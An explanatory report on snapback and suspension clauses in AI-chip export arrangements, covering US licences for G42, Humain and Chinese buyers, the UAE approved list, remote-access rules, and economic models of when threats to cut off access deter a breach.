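# Snapback mechanisms in technology-access agreements: suspending chip licences and trade concessions after a breach

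## What is a snapback clause, and what can it take back?

A snapback clause in an agreement restores a restriction that one side had lifted or suspended, once an event or decision named in advance occurs. Governments write such clauses when they grant something they may later want to withdraw: relief from sanctions, a lower tariff, or permission to buy controlled goods, such as the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. The grant is the concession, and the event or decision that starts its withdrawal is the trigger. The government that can withdraw the concession is the sender, and the state or company that would lose it is the target. RUSI's *Snapback* covers the best-known case, the return of United Nations sanctions on Iran in September 2025.

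A new sanction could do the same damage as a snapback, but governments would have to agree to it after the breach, when their positions may have diverged. Galbraith (2015) explains in *Ending Security Council Resolutions* that the governments most worried about Iranian cheating knew the Security Council could in theory vote for new sanctions later, but could not be sure of having the votes. With a snapback, governments agree to the penalty at signing, while everyone still wants the deal.

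Ordinary termination of a treaty releases both sides from their promises, while a snapback restores one identified restriction and may leave the rest of the agreement standing. The distinction is not perfectly clear, because the Iran clause legally worked by ending the parts of a resolution that had granted relief. Galbraith calls it a "trigger termination" and compares it with the exit clauses that make states more willing to join treaties. A fine is easier to distinguish from a snapback because it charges money for a past breach, and an offender who has paid can usually go on trading. US export regulations keep a similar distinction. The eCFR lists the suspension and revocation of export licences under *Protective administrative measures*, together with temporary orders that deny a party its export privileges.

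### The six parts

In a hypothetical agreement, a government lets its companies sell a foreign data-centre operator 100,000 AI chips over three years, and the operator promises to prevent diversion. Diversion means moving a controlled item, or access to it, to a user or use that the permission does not cover. The promise is the obligation, and its wording matters. For example, a ban on resale would still let the operator rent the chips to the companies that the seller's government wanted to keep from using them.

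Someone then has to check whether the operator is keeping the promise, because an undetected breach won't trigger the clause, however severe its terms. Monitoring could use sales records, visits to the building or signals from the chips themselves, but for chips it is a weak part of the structure. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that US export controls assume someone can check who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries and stop barred companies from renting equivalent computing power. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

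The trigger turns a suspected breach into a legal consequence. Galbraith divides it into three choices: who may set it off, what standard they must apply, and how long the consequence takes to take effect. The chip agreement might require either one minister's belief or an inspector's finding. The Iran clause set a low threshold, letting any state in the deal act on its own belief that another party was significantly failing to perform. Galbraith thought this was justified in that negotiation but advised higher thresholds in most others, because a trigger that one government can use alone gives up some fairness to the target in return for effectiveness.

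The default rule follows the trigger and determines whether the relief continues or the restriction returns if nobody does anything more. The penalty is whatever the target then loses, which could be every remaining shipment, only the newest chips, or one quarter's allotment. The last part is the route back to compliance, which sets out what the operator must do to have its shipments restored and who decides whether it has done enough. Drafters can neglect this part, but an operator with no way back has little reason to improve its conduct once the shipments have stopped. Even the Iran clause had a limited exit, since the complaining state could stop the process by withdrawing its notice within thirty days.

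### What happens if nobody acts

Three forms of snapback differ chiefly in their default rule:

- A restriction returns unless someone votes to stop it: under the Iran clause, the old sanctions came back thirty days after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to continue the relief.
- A suspension expires on a set date: the US Affiliates Rule, an export control on companies that blacklisted firms own, is on hold only until 10 January 2027.
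- An official may withdraw a permission at will: every US export licence is open to revocation without notice.

A Security Council resolution normally stays in force until another resolution ends it, and any of the five permanent members can veto the second one. Opinio Juris' *The Security Council Resolution on the Iran Deal* (2015) traces the name for this, the "reverse veto", to the legal scholar David Caron, who had proposed that the Council write a different voting procedure into the resolution itself. The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal avoided this problem by having the Council vote on keeping the sanctions relief, so a single permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could restore them with its veto.

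When a suspension expires, restrictions can return without a complaint or a breach. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on chips, published the Affiliates Rule in September 2025 and suspended it that November, after a trade truce with China. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless the agency extended it. Paul, Weiss' *White House Announces One Year Suspension of Export Controls Affiliates Rule* (2025) said the rule's licence requirements were due to "snap back into place". On the last day, BIS extended the suspension by two months, and according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), the requirements will return in January 2027 if the agency does nothing. The target therefore has to satisfy the sender at each renewal, even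 if it has kept its promises.

Under a licence, shipments continue until an official intervenes, but the official does not need a breach to do so. Before March 2011, the regulation allowed officials to suspend or revoke a licence when they knew that a violation had occurred or was about to occur. BIS deleted that condition, explaining in the Federal Register's *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations* (2011) that the government might also want to stop licensed exports for foreign policy reasons. The power to revoke is therefore wider than a snapback, because it has no trigger set out in advance. It can still supply the penalty in a snapback if an agreement or the licence conditions specify which conduct will end the buyer's access to the chips. A buyer that expects to lose its licence regardless of how it behaves gains little by behaving well.

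### What US officials can withdraw

An export licence is government permission to ship a controlled item to a named buyer for a stated use. Under BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, a licence for physical goods limits their quantity and value and generally lasts four years. Suspension pauses the permission and can be reversed, whereas after revocation the exporter must apply again. The regulations require each application to be decided or referred to the President within 90 days, not counting several kinds of delay. BIS can also stop a shipment at any stage and order cargo already in transit to be returned or unloaded at a port of call.

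Other instruments restrict a company across many transactions. A denial order bars a party from taking part in US-controlled exports. BIS can issue one and suspend it on condition of good conduct. A suspended denial order is itself a snapback, because the restriction already exists and takes effect if the company offends again. The Entity List names foreign parties that need a licence for US-controlled goods, and BIS usually refuses these licences. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes how some companies have avoided such lists by trading through affiliates with other names. The Affiliates Rule would close that gap by covering any company at least half owned by listed parties.

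These powers matter for AI because the United States has required licences for advanced chips bound for China since October 2022. The stated aim is to restrict exports that would "advance China's military modernization and surveillance efforts" (BIS, 2023). In October 2023 BIS extended the requirement to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, wherever they operate, and to more destinations, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It did so after seeing Chinese entities obtain restricted items through third countries, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand also bought chips and rented time on them to Chinese companies, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes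 as apparently lawful at the time. A worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule, never came into use. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the policy on China by moving certain chips from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. Since November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters have needed a licence to supply any data centre that they know gives companies from China, or from other countries under a US arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. They also need one for most sales to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

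### Delivered chips and future shipments

After a snapback, a customs authority can charge the old tariff on the next container that arrives. It cannot recover the duty it gave up on earlier containers, but this hardly matters, because a tariff concession applies to each shipment separately and stops benefiting future trade on the day the old rate returns. Chips, however, are durable, and an operator that has installed them can keep using them for years after its licence ends. Ending the licence cuts off future supplies of chips, spare parts, repairs, support and software updates, but it does not remove the chips already delivered.

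Suppose that the operator in the invented agreement has received 60,000 of its 100,000 chips when the seller's government finds a breach. If shipments stop, the operator loses the remaining 40,000 chips, or 40 per cent of what it bargained for. Losing parts and support will also make the 60,000 chips it holds less useful. If they lose a tenth of their value (an illustrative figure), that adds the equivalent of 6,000 chips, for a total loss of 46,000. More generally, with *N* chips promised, *D* delivered and a share *s* of their value dependent on continued support, the loss is (*N* − *D*) + *sD*.

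| Chips delivered | Chips still to withhold | Total loss in chips, if *s* is one tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 70,000 | 73,000 |
| 60,000 | 40,000 | 46,000 |
| 90,000 | 10,000 | 19,000 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

Each delivery leaves the sender with less to withhold. After the last one it can withhold only support, unless the operator wants another contract, so an operator that intends to cheat does best to wait. The delivery schedule therefore affects how strong the penalty is, even if it isn't written into the clause. A sender that ships most of the chips in the first year of a three-year contract loses most of its leverage for the remaining two years.

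Goods in transit fall between stock and flow. If 5,000 of the remaining 40,000 chips were at sea, BIS could order them back, though it is not always so strict. The November 2026 rule let shipments already on their way finish under the old terms if they arrived within 30 days, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The return of a restriction also does not normally make past deliveries unlawful. Brookings' *Countering misconceptions about sanctions snapback* bases this on the basic principle of American law that nobody can be punished for conduct that was not a crime when it occurred. But if the application for the first 60,000 chips had misrepresented the operator's customers, the licence would be void under the regulations from the day of issue. The parties could then face penalties for exports that had seemed lawful, although the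 chips would still be in the operator's building in another country.

US rules extend some control over equipment after delivery. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) changed the treatment of software licence keys, the codes that unlock a program. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* explains that a key now counts as a new export of the software it unlocks, and that the change also affects hardware that depends on such keys. A cut-off can therefore affect a lawfully delivered machine if it needs a new key each year, but not one that runs without a key.

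The November 2026 rule goes further, because chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if the data centre starts renting them to restricted companies above a threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that threshold at the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. The rule's legal basis is open to argument. WilmerHale points to earlier BIS advice that selling computing capacity fell outside the regulations, but Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS now maintains its controls have always covered chips whose main user is a restricted company with remote access. Data centres that already served restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The Vanguard USA reports that those that do not will face restrictions on their future exports, which is a small loss for an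 operator that already has all the chips it wants.

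## What can the United States suspend under current AI chip agreements?

Between November 2025 and November 2026 the US government set new terms for selling AI chips to the Gulf states, to China and to data centres with Chinese customers. Some of these sales need a licence, which officials can withdraw. Others no longer need one, so officials would have to bring back the licence requirement before they could stop them.

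### Notice and appeal

BIS's *Part 750* allows officials to revise a licence without notice as well as revoke it, so BIS can impose penalties short of revocation. Officials could halve the number of chips, remove one data centre from the licence or add a reporting duty. The eCFR has similar wording for licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to export certain goods without applying for a licence.

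Companies get more protection when they apply for a licence than when they lose one. When BIS decides that it intends to refuse a licence, it must tell the applicant within five days. It must also cite the legal basis, give its reasons as far as national security and foreign policy permit, and identify any changes that would lead it to reconsider. The applicant then has 20 days to reply and, after a final refusal, 45 days to appeal. Part 750 of the regulations does not require these steps for a revocation. A company can still use the general appeals procedure in Part 756, which is open to anyone directly harmed by a BIS decision. But the appeal goes to the official who heads BIS, and the revocation normally stays in force during the appeal.

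The company that loses the licence is often not the one that broke the terms. For exports from the United States, the exporter must hold the licence and pass its conditions on to the buyer in writing. If a foreign data centre misuses its chips, BIS withdraws the seller's licence, and both seller and buyer lose the rest of the sale.

### The approvals for G42 and Humain

In November 2025 the US government approved chip sales to two state-backed AI companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Humain in Saudi Arabia. According to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, each may buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300s. The department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It said its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would monitor compliance and was discussing the requirements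 with the companies, which suggests that some details were still open when it announced the sales.

The department did not publish the requirements or name a penalty for breaking them. That leaves the penalty Part 750 always allows, which is to block delivery of any of the 35,000 chips the seller has not yet delivered, but shipments continue unless officials act.

Two agreements between governments underlie the approvals, and their terms are also unpublished. The US-UAE agreement dates from May 2025 and covers AI and semiconductors. BIS has praised the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion and keeps an export control officer in the country. It is unclear whether a breach by G42 would count as a breach by the UAE, or whether the UAE has a right to consultations before the United States stops a shipment. Emirati investment may also be part of the bargain. When BIS explained why it was loosening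 controls on the UAE in July 2026, it cited this investment, which it put at over $1 trillion, but did not make further investment a condition.

A secret trigger can still deter a company that knows what it is, and G42's managers may know exactly which conduct would make them lose their chips. Secrecy has more effect on the United States, because its officials can overlook a breach without other buyers or the public noticing. Congress can partly check this. According to the Office of Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power*, the Commerce Department must hand over information from the export licensing system when the chair or senior minority member of the responsible committee asks for it. That duty would probably cover the conditions on a licence, but it need not cover a diplomatic agreement.

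### H200 sales to China

The January 2026 rule on China covers chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip exchanges data with its memory. To get case-by-case review, the exporter must also certify to BIS a list of facts about the sale.

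One certificate limits the total computing power of a chip model exported to China and Macau to half of what its maker has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. BIS counts American shipments from the model's launch to the date of the application. If Nvidia had shipped one million H200s in the United States by that date, it could send up to 500,000 to China. Because the American total is cumulative, the export cap can rise but not fall. The cap limits the size of the concession, but it does not help discipline a Chinese buyer, whose conduct cannot affect the ratio.

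The supply condition has a similar weakness. An exporter must certify that it will not fill a Chinese order if doing so would delay any American customer's order for its advanced chips. A shortage in the United States could therefore halt deliveries to a buyer that had kept every promise.

The terms on customers depend on the buyer's conduct. The buyer must have procedures for checking its own customers, so that military users and other barred parties cannot reach the chips remotely. The exporter must describe these procedures and the building's physical security to BIS, and must list any intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that the buyer will not pass on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) to customers not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. A breach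 of this last promise would be hard to detect from outside, because a weights file can be copied without moving any chips, and BIS did not provide for inspections inside the data centre to check the promise. BIS committed to routinely confirming the certificates by "any methods it deems appropriate".

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory must test a sample to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter declared. The laboratory may have no financial stake in any party to the sale. The rule's testing provisions contain the only suspension clause that BIS wrote out in full. BIS may disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, which suspends case-by-case review for every exporter using that laboratory. The suspension ends for an exporter when it tells BIS that it has chosen another qualified laboratory. The clause covers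 only the testing, not how a Chinese buyer uses the chips.

Testing in the United States also gives the government a financial interest in the trade. Chips that enter the country for testing would presumably incur a 25 per cent import tariff, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). If sales were halted, the Treasury would lose that revenue and the chipmakers would lose their customers.

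On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records of what BIS had approved under this policy. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China. BIS approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

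The number of chips approved is a poor guide to the number delivered. The entries in the records are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that about ten companies had been cleared to buy H200s by May, but no chips had been delivered. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia said after the release that it had received some licences but had "since stopped shipping H200s to China", according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

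On paper, the United States could still withhold nearly all of this concession. The threat is weaker than it appears, because revoking an H200 licence takes little from a buyer to whom Nvidia has already stopped shipping the chips. BIS probably has more influence through the roughly 2.5 million chips that companies requested and it did not approve. A buyer that hopes for a larger allotment has a reason to avoid violations, even if its current licence is unused.

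The records also show that the policy does not impose an automatic penalty. All four of those companies appear on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31 per cent of the approved chips. Inquisitr notes that some recipients joined the list only after BIS had cleared their licences. The January rule bars military end users as the export regulations define them, but a Pentagon listing does not cancel a buyer's licence. BIS would have to decide to revoke it.

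### The UAE's approved list

In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into a group of countries with easier access to controlled American goods. For AI chips, BIS kept the licence requirement for the country but removed it for buyers on a list. The rule's text therefore does not fully support either journalists' reports that the change removed licensing requirements or the account given by lawyers. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* says the change widened access to licence exceptions "rather than removing licensing requirements, as often reported".

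The list, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), has three parts:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors.
- G42, including its cloud subsidiary, and Core42.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

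A shipment needs no licence if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. If G42 received chips for an unlisted Emirati company to use, the seller would still need a licence. MGX, an Emirati company that BIS names separately, is not on the list, but BIS has promised to look favourably on licence applications involving it.

Squire Patton Boggs' description fits the military goods and satellite parts in the same rule, which approved buyers can receive under a licence exception with its own conditions. It does not fit the chips, because G42 and Core42 cannot use that exception but may receive advanced chips without a licence, according to Mondaq. At first, BIS changed the text of the regulation only for the less powerful of two classes of AI chip. For the more powerful class, it announced in the rule's preamble that it would not enforce the licence requirement against sales to approved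 buyers. The November 2026 rule then added a UAE licence requirement to the regulations for advanced chips generally, with an exception for pre-approved entities, according to Holland & Knight.

BIS gave up a good deal of control over the listed buyers. Unlike a licence, the list in the July rule sets no limit on quantity, so it has no equivalent of the 35,000-chip ceiling that applied to G42 in November 2025. The security and reporting terms may no longer apply either. BIS's *Part 750* releases foreign buyers from licence conditions once the goods can reach them without a licence. If G42's terms were ordinary licence conditions, they probably stopped applying on 10 July 2026. They could still apply through a separate contract or the agreement between the governments. The UAE rule did not benefit Humain, whose conditions still apply.

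BIS kept control over who is on the list. It issued the July rule without public comment or a waiting period, relying on an exemption in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and it could remove a company in the same way. It has previously withdrawn standing permissions from the Chinese plants of Samsung and SK Hynix. Controls on dangerous uses and users still apply to approved companies, so a listed buyer needs a licence for a barred use. However, the rule does not identify any breach that would lead to a company's removal.

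The approval for G42 and Core42 instead lasts 270 days and "shall automatically expire on April 6, 2027" unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS explained in the preamble that both must become US companies by then or apply for a new approval. It did not define "US company", and the binding text refers only to notice from BIS. Under that wording, G42 could move its headquarters to the United States and still lose its approval if BIS did not give notice.

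When a company applies for approval, the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, and must consider the company's ability to comply and its track record. A diversion in early 2027 could therefore lead the Secretary to deny G42's renewal, although the rule does not guarantee this. If G42's approval expired, sellers would need licences only for further shipments to it. Because there is no limit on quantity before April, a buyer that doubted its chances of renewal would have reason to import early.

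The other listed buyers, the eight American companies and the UAE government, have licence-free access with no expiry date, so it continues until BIS changes the rule.

### Remote access and the five countries

BIS intended the November 2026 rule to stop companies from getting around chip controls by renting computing power in third countries. The restricted companies are those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in one of the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The licence requirement applies to data centres that give these companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. BIS adds together data centres that share computing resources, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing the work among sites.

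The threshold, equal to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, is low compared with the Gulf approvals. The GB300 is more powerful than either chip, so an operator with 35,000 of them would exceed the threshold by renting about 2 per cent of its capacity, or less, to restricted companies.

BIS put much of the burden of detection on exporters. According to National Law Review, they must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the operator cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of the restricted use. The rule also applies when an operator rents to an intermediary that trains AI models for a Chinese company. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt if the operator files a report.

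Because the requirement also covers chips already delivered, it comes closer than anything in the Gulf or China arrangements to a trigger based on the operator's own conduct. BIS fixed the threshold in advance, and any operator can calculate whether it has crossed it. But BIS would have to find out that an operator had crossed the threshold and then choose a penalty, which could include placing the operator on the Entity List. BIS can also act before anyone crosses the threshold, by informing a seller that a particular shipment poses an unacceptable risk and now needs a licence.

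For operators that already served restricted companies, the 90 days to obtain a licence end on 17 February 2027. BIS has at least 90 days to decide an application, so an operator that applied in December could reach the deadline without an answer. The threatened penalty is "future export restrictions", as quoted from the rule in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), but BIS has not specified how long these restrictions would last or which shipments they would cover.

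BIS sees a higher risk of diversion in the five countries subject to a separate licence requirement (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil). It will judge each application partly on the country's export controls and its cooperation with American enforcement. A government that improves both could get easier access for its data centres, but BIS has not set a standard for exemption.

Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement in these five countries as long as the exporter reports its shipments every month. The reports must identify the parties, the final destination, and the product, its quantity and its computing power. If the exporter does not meet this duty, it cannot use the exemption, and the licence requirement returns without a new decision by BIS. This small, technical snapback is a penalty for the seller's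 poor record-keeping. Diversion by the buyer would trigger it only if the diversion also made the reports false or incomplete.

BIS also warned governments that the Commerce Department will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and consider measures such as restricting their exports to the United States, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. Foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion could face Entity List designation or temporary export bans. The warning extends the possible penalty from chips to ordinary trade, which could matter more to a government than losing a few data centres. But BIS did not define tolerance, set a deadline or commit to acting.

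### Snapbacks and official discretion

Only two of these provisions are snapbacks that work without a further decision by an official: the expiry of G42's and Core42's approval, and the reporting condition on sales to American-owned buyers in the five countries. Diversion does not directly trigger either one. The remote-access threshold depends on what an operator does with its chips, but only the duty to obtain a licence is automatic, and officials decide whether to penalise an operator that ignores it. The remaining provisions require officials to act, although the unpublished terms for G42 and Humain could contain a proper snapback.

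| Arrangement | Condition | Trigger | Penalty | Default rule | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 and Humain approvals, November 2025 (for G42, largely overtaken in July 2026) | Unpublished security and reporting terms | Unpublished; BIS can also act without a breach | Loss of undelivered chips, up to 35,000 each | Shipments continue | Discretion, unless the unpublished terms set a trigger |
| H200-class licences for China | Volume cap, customer checks, testing in the United States | BIS decides to suspend or revoke | Loss of undelivered chips | Licence runs until it expires | Discretion |
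| Laboratories that test H200-class chips | Exporter uses a qualified laboratory | BIS disqualifies the laboratory | Exporter loses case-by-case review | Suspension lasts until the exporter names a new laboratory | Discretionary trigger, automatic suspension |
| G42 and Core42 on the UAE list | Become US companies or win a new approval | 6 April 2027 arrives without notice from BIS | Loss of licence-free access to new chips | Restriction returns | Snapback by date |
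| Other buyers on the UAE list | Stay on the list | BIS amends the list | Loss of licence-free access to new chips | Access continues | Discretion |
| Data centres serving restricted companies | Stay within 12 million TPP or obtain a licence | Operator exceeds the threshold | Licence duty, then possible export restrictions | Licence duty applies; penalties wait for BIS | Automatic duty, discretionary penalty |
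| American-owned buyers in the five countries | Exporter reports every month | Exporter fails to report | Loss of the licence exemption | Restriction returns | Snapback on conduct |
| Governments that tolerate evasion | Undefined | Commerce Department decides to act | Possible import restrictions | Trade continues | Discretion |

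## When is a threat to cut off access believable?

Most penalties in current US chip arrangements take effect only if officials decide to impose them, so a buyer tempted to cheat has to guess whether officials would do so. The threat deters the buyer only if the buyer expects to lose more from a breach than it would gain, and if the government would be better off suspending access than letting the breach pass.

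### What a breach would cost the target

Let *G* be the target's gain from a breach and *L* the value of the access it would lose. Let *p* be the chance that the sender detects the breach, and *q* the chance that suspension follows detection. A target that goes by average outcomes complies if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *G*

In an invented example, a data-centre operator could earn an extra $0.4 billion by secretly renting chips to a barred company. A full cut-off would cost it $2 billion, and the sender has a 30 per cent chance of detecting the breach. If the operator sees a 90 per cent chance of suspension once it is caught, its expected loss is 0.3 × 0.9 × $2 billion, or $0.54 billion, which is more than it would earn by cheating. If it sees a 50 per cent chance, the expected loss drops to $0.30 billion and cheating is profitable. The operator breaks even when it puts the chance of suspension at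 about 67 per cent.

Stockpiling can make the threat ineffective even when the operator has little doubt that suspension would follow. If the operator builds up enough spare chips to halve its loss to $1 billion, its expected loss at *q* = 0.9 is only $0.27 billion.

The sender could instead threaten a milder penalty that it would be more willing to carry out, such as withholding chips worth $0.8 billion. If this penalty followed 95 per cent of detected breaches, it would deter the operator only if the sender detected more than about 53 per cent of breaches. A full cut-off would deter the operator at any detection rate above 40 per cent, even if the operator saw only a 50 per cent chance that the sender would impose it after detecting a breach. With these figures, the milder penalty deters more only if that chance is below 38 per cent.

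| Threat | *L* | *q* | Expected loss at *p* = 0.3 | Detection rate needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cut-off, firmly expected | $2.0bn | 0.90 | $0.54bn | 22% |
| Full cut-off, doubted | $2.0bn | 0.50 | $0.30bn | 40% |
| Full cut-off after stockpiling | $1.0bn | 0.90 | $0.27bn | 44% |
| Milder penalty | $0.8bn | 0.95 | $0.23bn | 53% |

Because *p*, *q* and *L* are multiplied together, a low value for any one of them can make the threat ineffective. If the sender detected only one breach in ten, the operator's expected loss from cheating would be $0.2 billion, half of what it gains, even if the sender always cut off access after detecting a breach.

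Research on past threats suggests that *L* is important. *Success of Economic Sanctions Threats* found that threats were much more effective when carrying them out would cost the target more. *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, a study of US foreign aid, argues that a government can threaten a country more effectively if it already gives that country aid. A chip concession resembles aid because it also gives the recipient something the sender can take away.

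According to *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), a sender gets the most power from inputs that many industries use, that add a lot of value and that buyers cannot easily replace. In the paper's model, a sender can also increase *L* with a joint threat, under which a target that breaches one relationship loses several others too. For example, a government might threaten to block both chips and access to dollar banking. If our operator also had $2 billion of dollar business to lose, its expected loss would be $0.6 billion even at *q* = 0.5. However, a wider penalty usually costs the sender more too, which could reduce *q*. The model largely avoids this problem by assuming that each target firm is too small for its exclusion to change prices or quantities. That is more realistic for a small importer than for Tencent or G42.

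*L* can also shrink over time as targets find substitutes, and repeated threats of a cut-off give them a reason to do so. *Geoeconomic Pressure* (Clayton, Coppola and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to analyse companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports. Chinese technology firms said US pressure was hurting them, but also that they were buying some chips from Samsung and other Asian suppliers and spending more on domestic replacements. Tariffs mainly led companies to change their prices, whereas export controls disproportionately led them to invest in research and development. Companies may exaggerate such plans to investors, and the research may not produce a competitive chip.

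### What suspension would cost the sender

Suspending access may bring the target back into compliance and convince other buyers that the sender will enforce its terms. But the sender also loses sales, risks retaliation and, if the target is an ally, strains the alliance. It will suspend access only if it values future compliance and its reputation more than avoiding these harms.

The target cannot observe these values exactly, so it must estimate *q*. Suppose the operator thinks enforcement could be worth anything from nothing to $2 billion to the sender, with every value equally likely. If suspension would cost the sender $0.2 billion, enforcement is worth more than that in nine cases out of ten, so *q* is 0.9. If the operator is a more important customer and suspension would cost $1 billion, *q* is 0.5. The same clause would therefore deter the minor customer but not the major one, even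 if both had the same amount to gain and lose.

BIS cited investment by the UAE, an important partner, when it loosened controls in July 2026. If officials thought punishing G42 would risk even a small part of that investment, they would have a strong reason to overlook a breach.

A threat to cut off access can be believable even if carrying it out would also hurt the side making the threat. The economists Eaton and Engers used game theory to study sanctions that harm both sides and found that the side threatening them can still extract concessions. The threat alone can be enough, provided the penalty depends on what the target does next.

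Most trade relationships are also lopsided. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, simulated a break in trade between every pair of 80 economies, or 3,160 breaks. In the median pair, one country lost more than four times as large a share of its economic activity as the other. The United States lost a smaller share than its partner in all 79 of its pairs, and China did in all but one of its own. Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of their economic activity in a break with the United States, which would lose about 1 per cent or less.

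These ratios may make American threats look more believable than they are. Bhattathiripad and Veetil attribute the link between size and power almost entirely to the same dollar loss being a smaller share of a larger economy. The United States could therefore lose about as many dollars as its partner, and the companies that lost them would have good reason to lobby against the suspension. The simulation also cuts nearly all trade between two countries and holds prices fixed, whereas a chip suspension stops trade in one kind of product and gives markets time to adjust.

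Bapat and Kwon (2014) use a game-theoretic model in *When Are Sanctions Effective?* to argue that governments often have reasons not to enforce their own sanctions, because enforcement restricts their own firms' business and a foreign rival may take over the customers those firms lose. In the chip trade, Clayton, Coppola and colleagues found that Nvidia and the Dutch equipment maker ASML reported lost sales, mostly in China. Foreign competition weakens the threat because the target can replace part of what it loses and the sanctioning country may lose the customer for good.

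A sender can reduce this problem by persuading other countries to join the suspension. *Bystander on the Fence* (2026) models a third country that can join sanctions or keep trading with the target, and applies the model to the 2022 sanctions on Russian oil. A coalition that accounts for much of the demand for the target's exports can achieve outcomes that the sender could not achieve alone. But for the harshest outcomes, the sender may have to pay the third country so much that the sender would be better off with its own embargo. A chip coalition would need rival suppliers rather than buyers, but those suppliers would probably also want compensation for lost sales.

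The wider relationship between the two governments also affects *q*. In the model in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner, 1998), a sender is more willing to sanction a target with which it expects frequent conflict, but that target is also more reluctant to give in because it fears that a concession will weaken it in the next dispute. A friendly government would concede more readily, but the sender is less willing to punish it. This suggests that Chinese buyers have good reason to believe an American threat but may not think compliance is worthwhile, while Emirati buyers value the relationship but may doubt that the United States would risk it.

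### Renegotiation after a breach

Before signing, a sender benefits from threatening a severe penalty. After a breach, that penalty may hurt both sides, and they can avoid it by agreeing on a lesser one. An automatic clause does not remove this temptation, because the parties that wrote it can usually agree to waive it.

Suppose a full cut-off would cost the operator $2 billion and the sender $1 billion, after allowing for any gain in the sender's reputation. Settling would save them $3 billion in total. If they share that saving equally, the operator pays the sender $0.5 billion, and each side is $1.5 billion better off than under the cut-off. An operator that expects this settlement will treat the penalty as $0.5 billion rather than $2 billion. Even if every detected breach led to payment, the sender would have to detect more than 80 per cent of breaches to deter the operator.

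More generally, if the sender would lose *C* from the cut-off, an equal split gives a payment of (*L* − *C*) / 2. The target pays less the more the sender would lose, and pays nothing if both would lose the same amount.

The Chinese telecoms company ZTE negotiated an end to a US export ban in 2018 by paying a fine and accepting new conditions. A government may also waive a penalty because it needs the target's help elsewhere, as the United States did with Pakistan when it wanted Pakistani support in Afghanistan.

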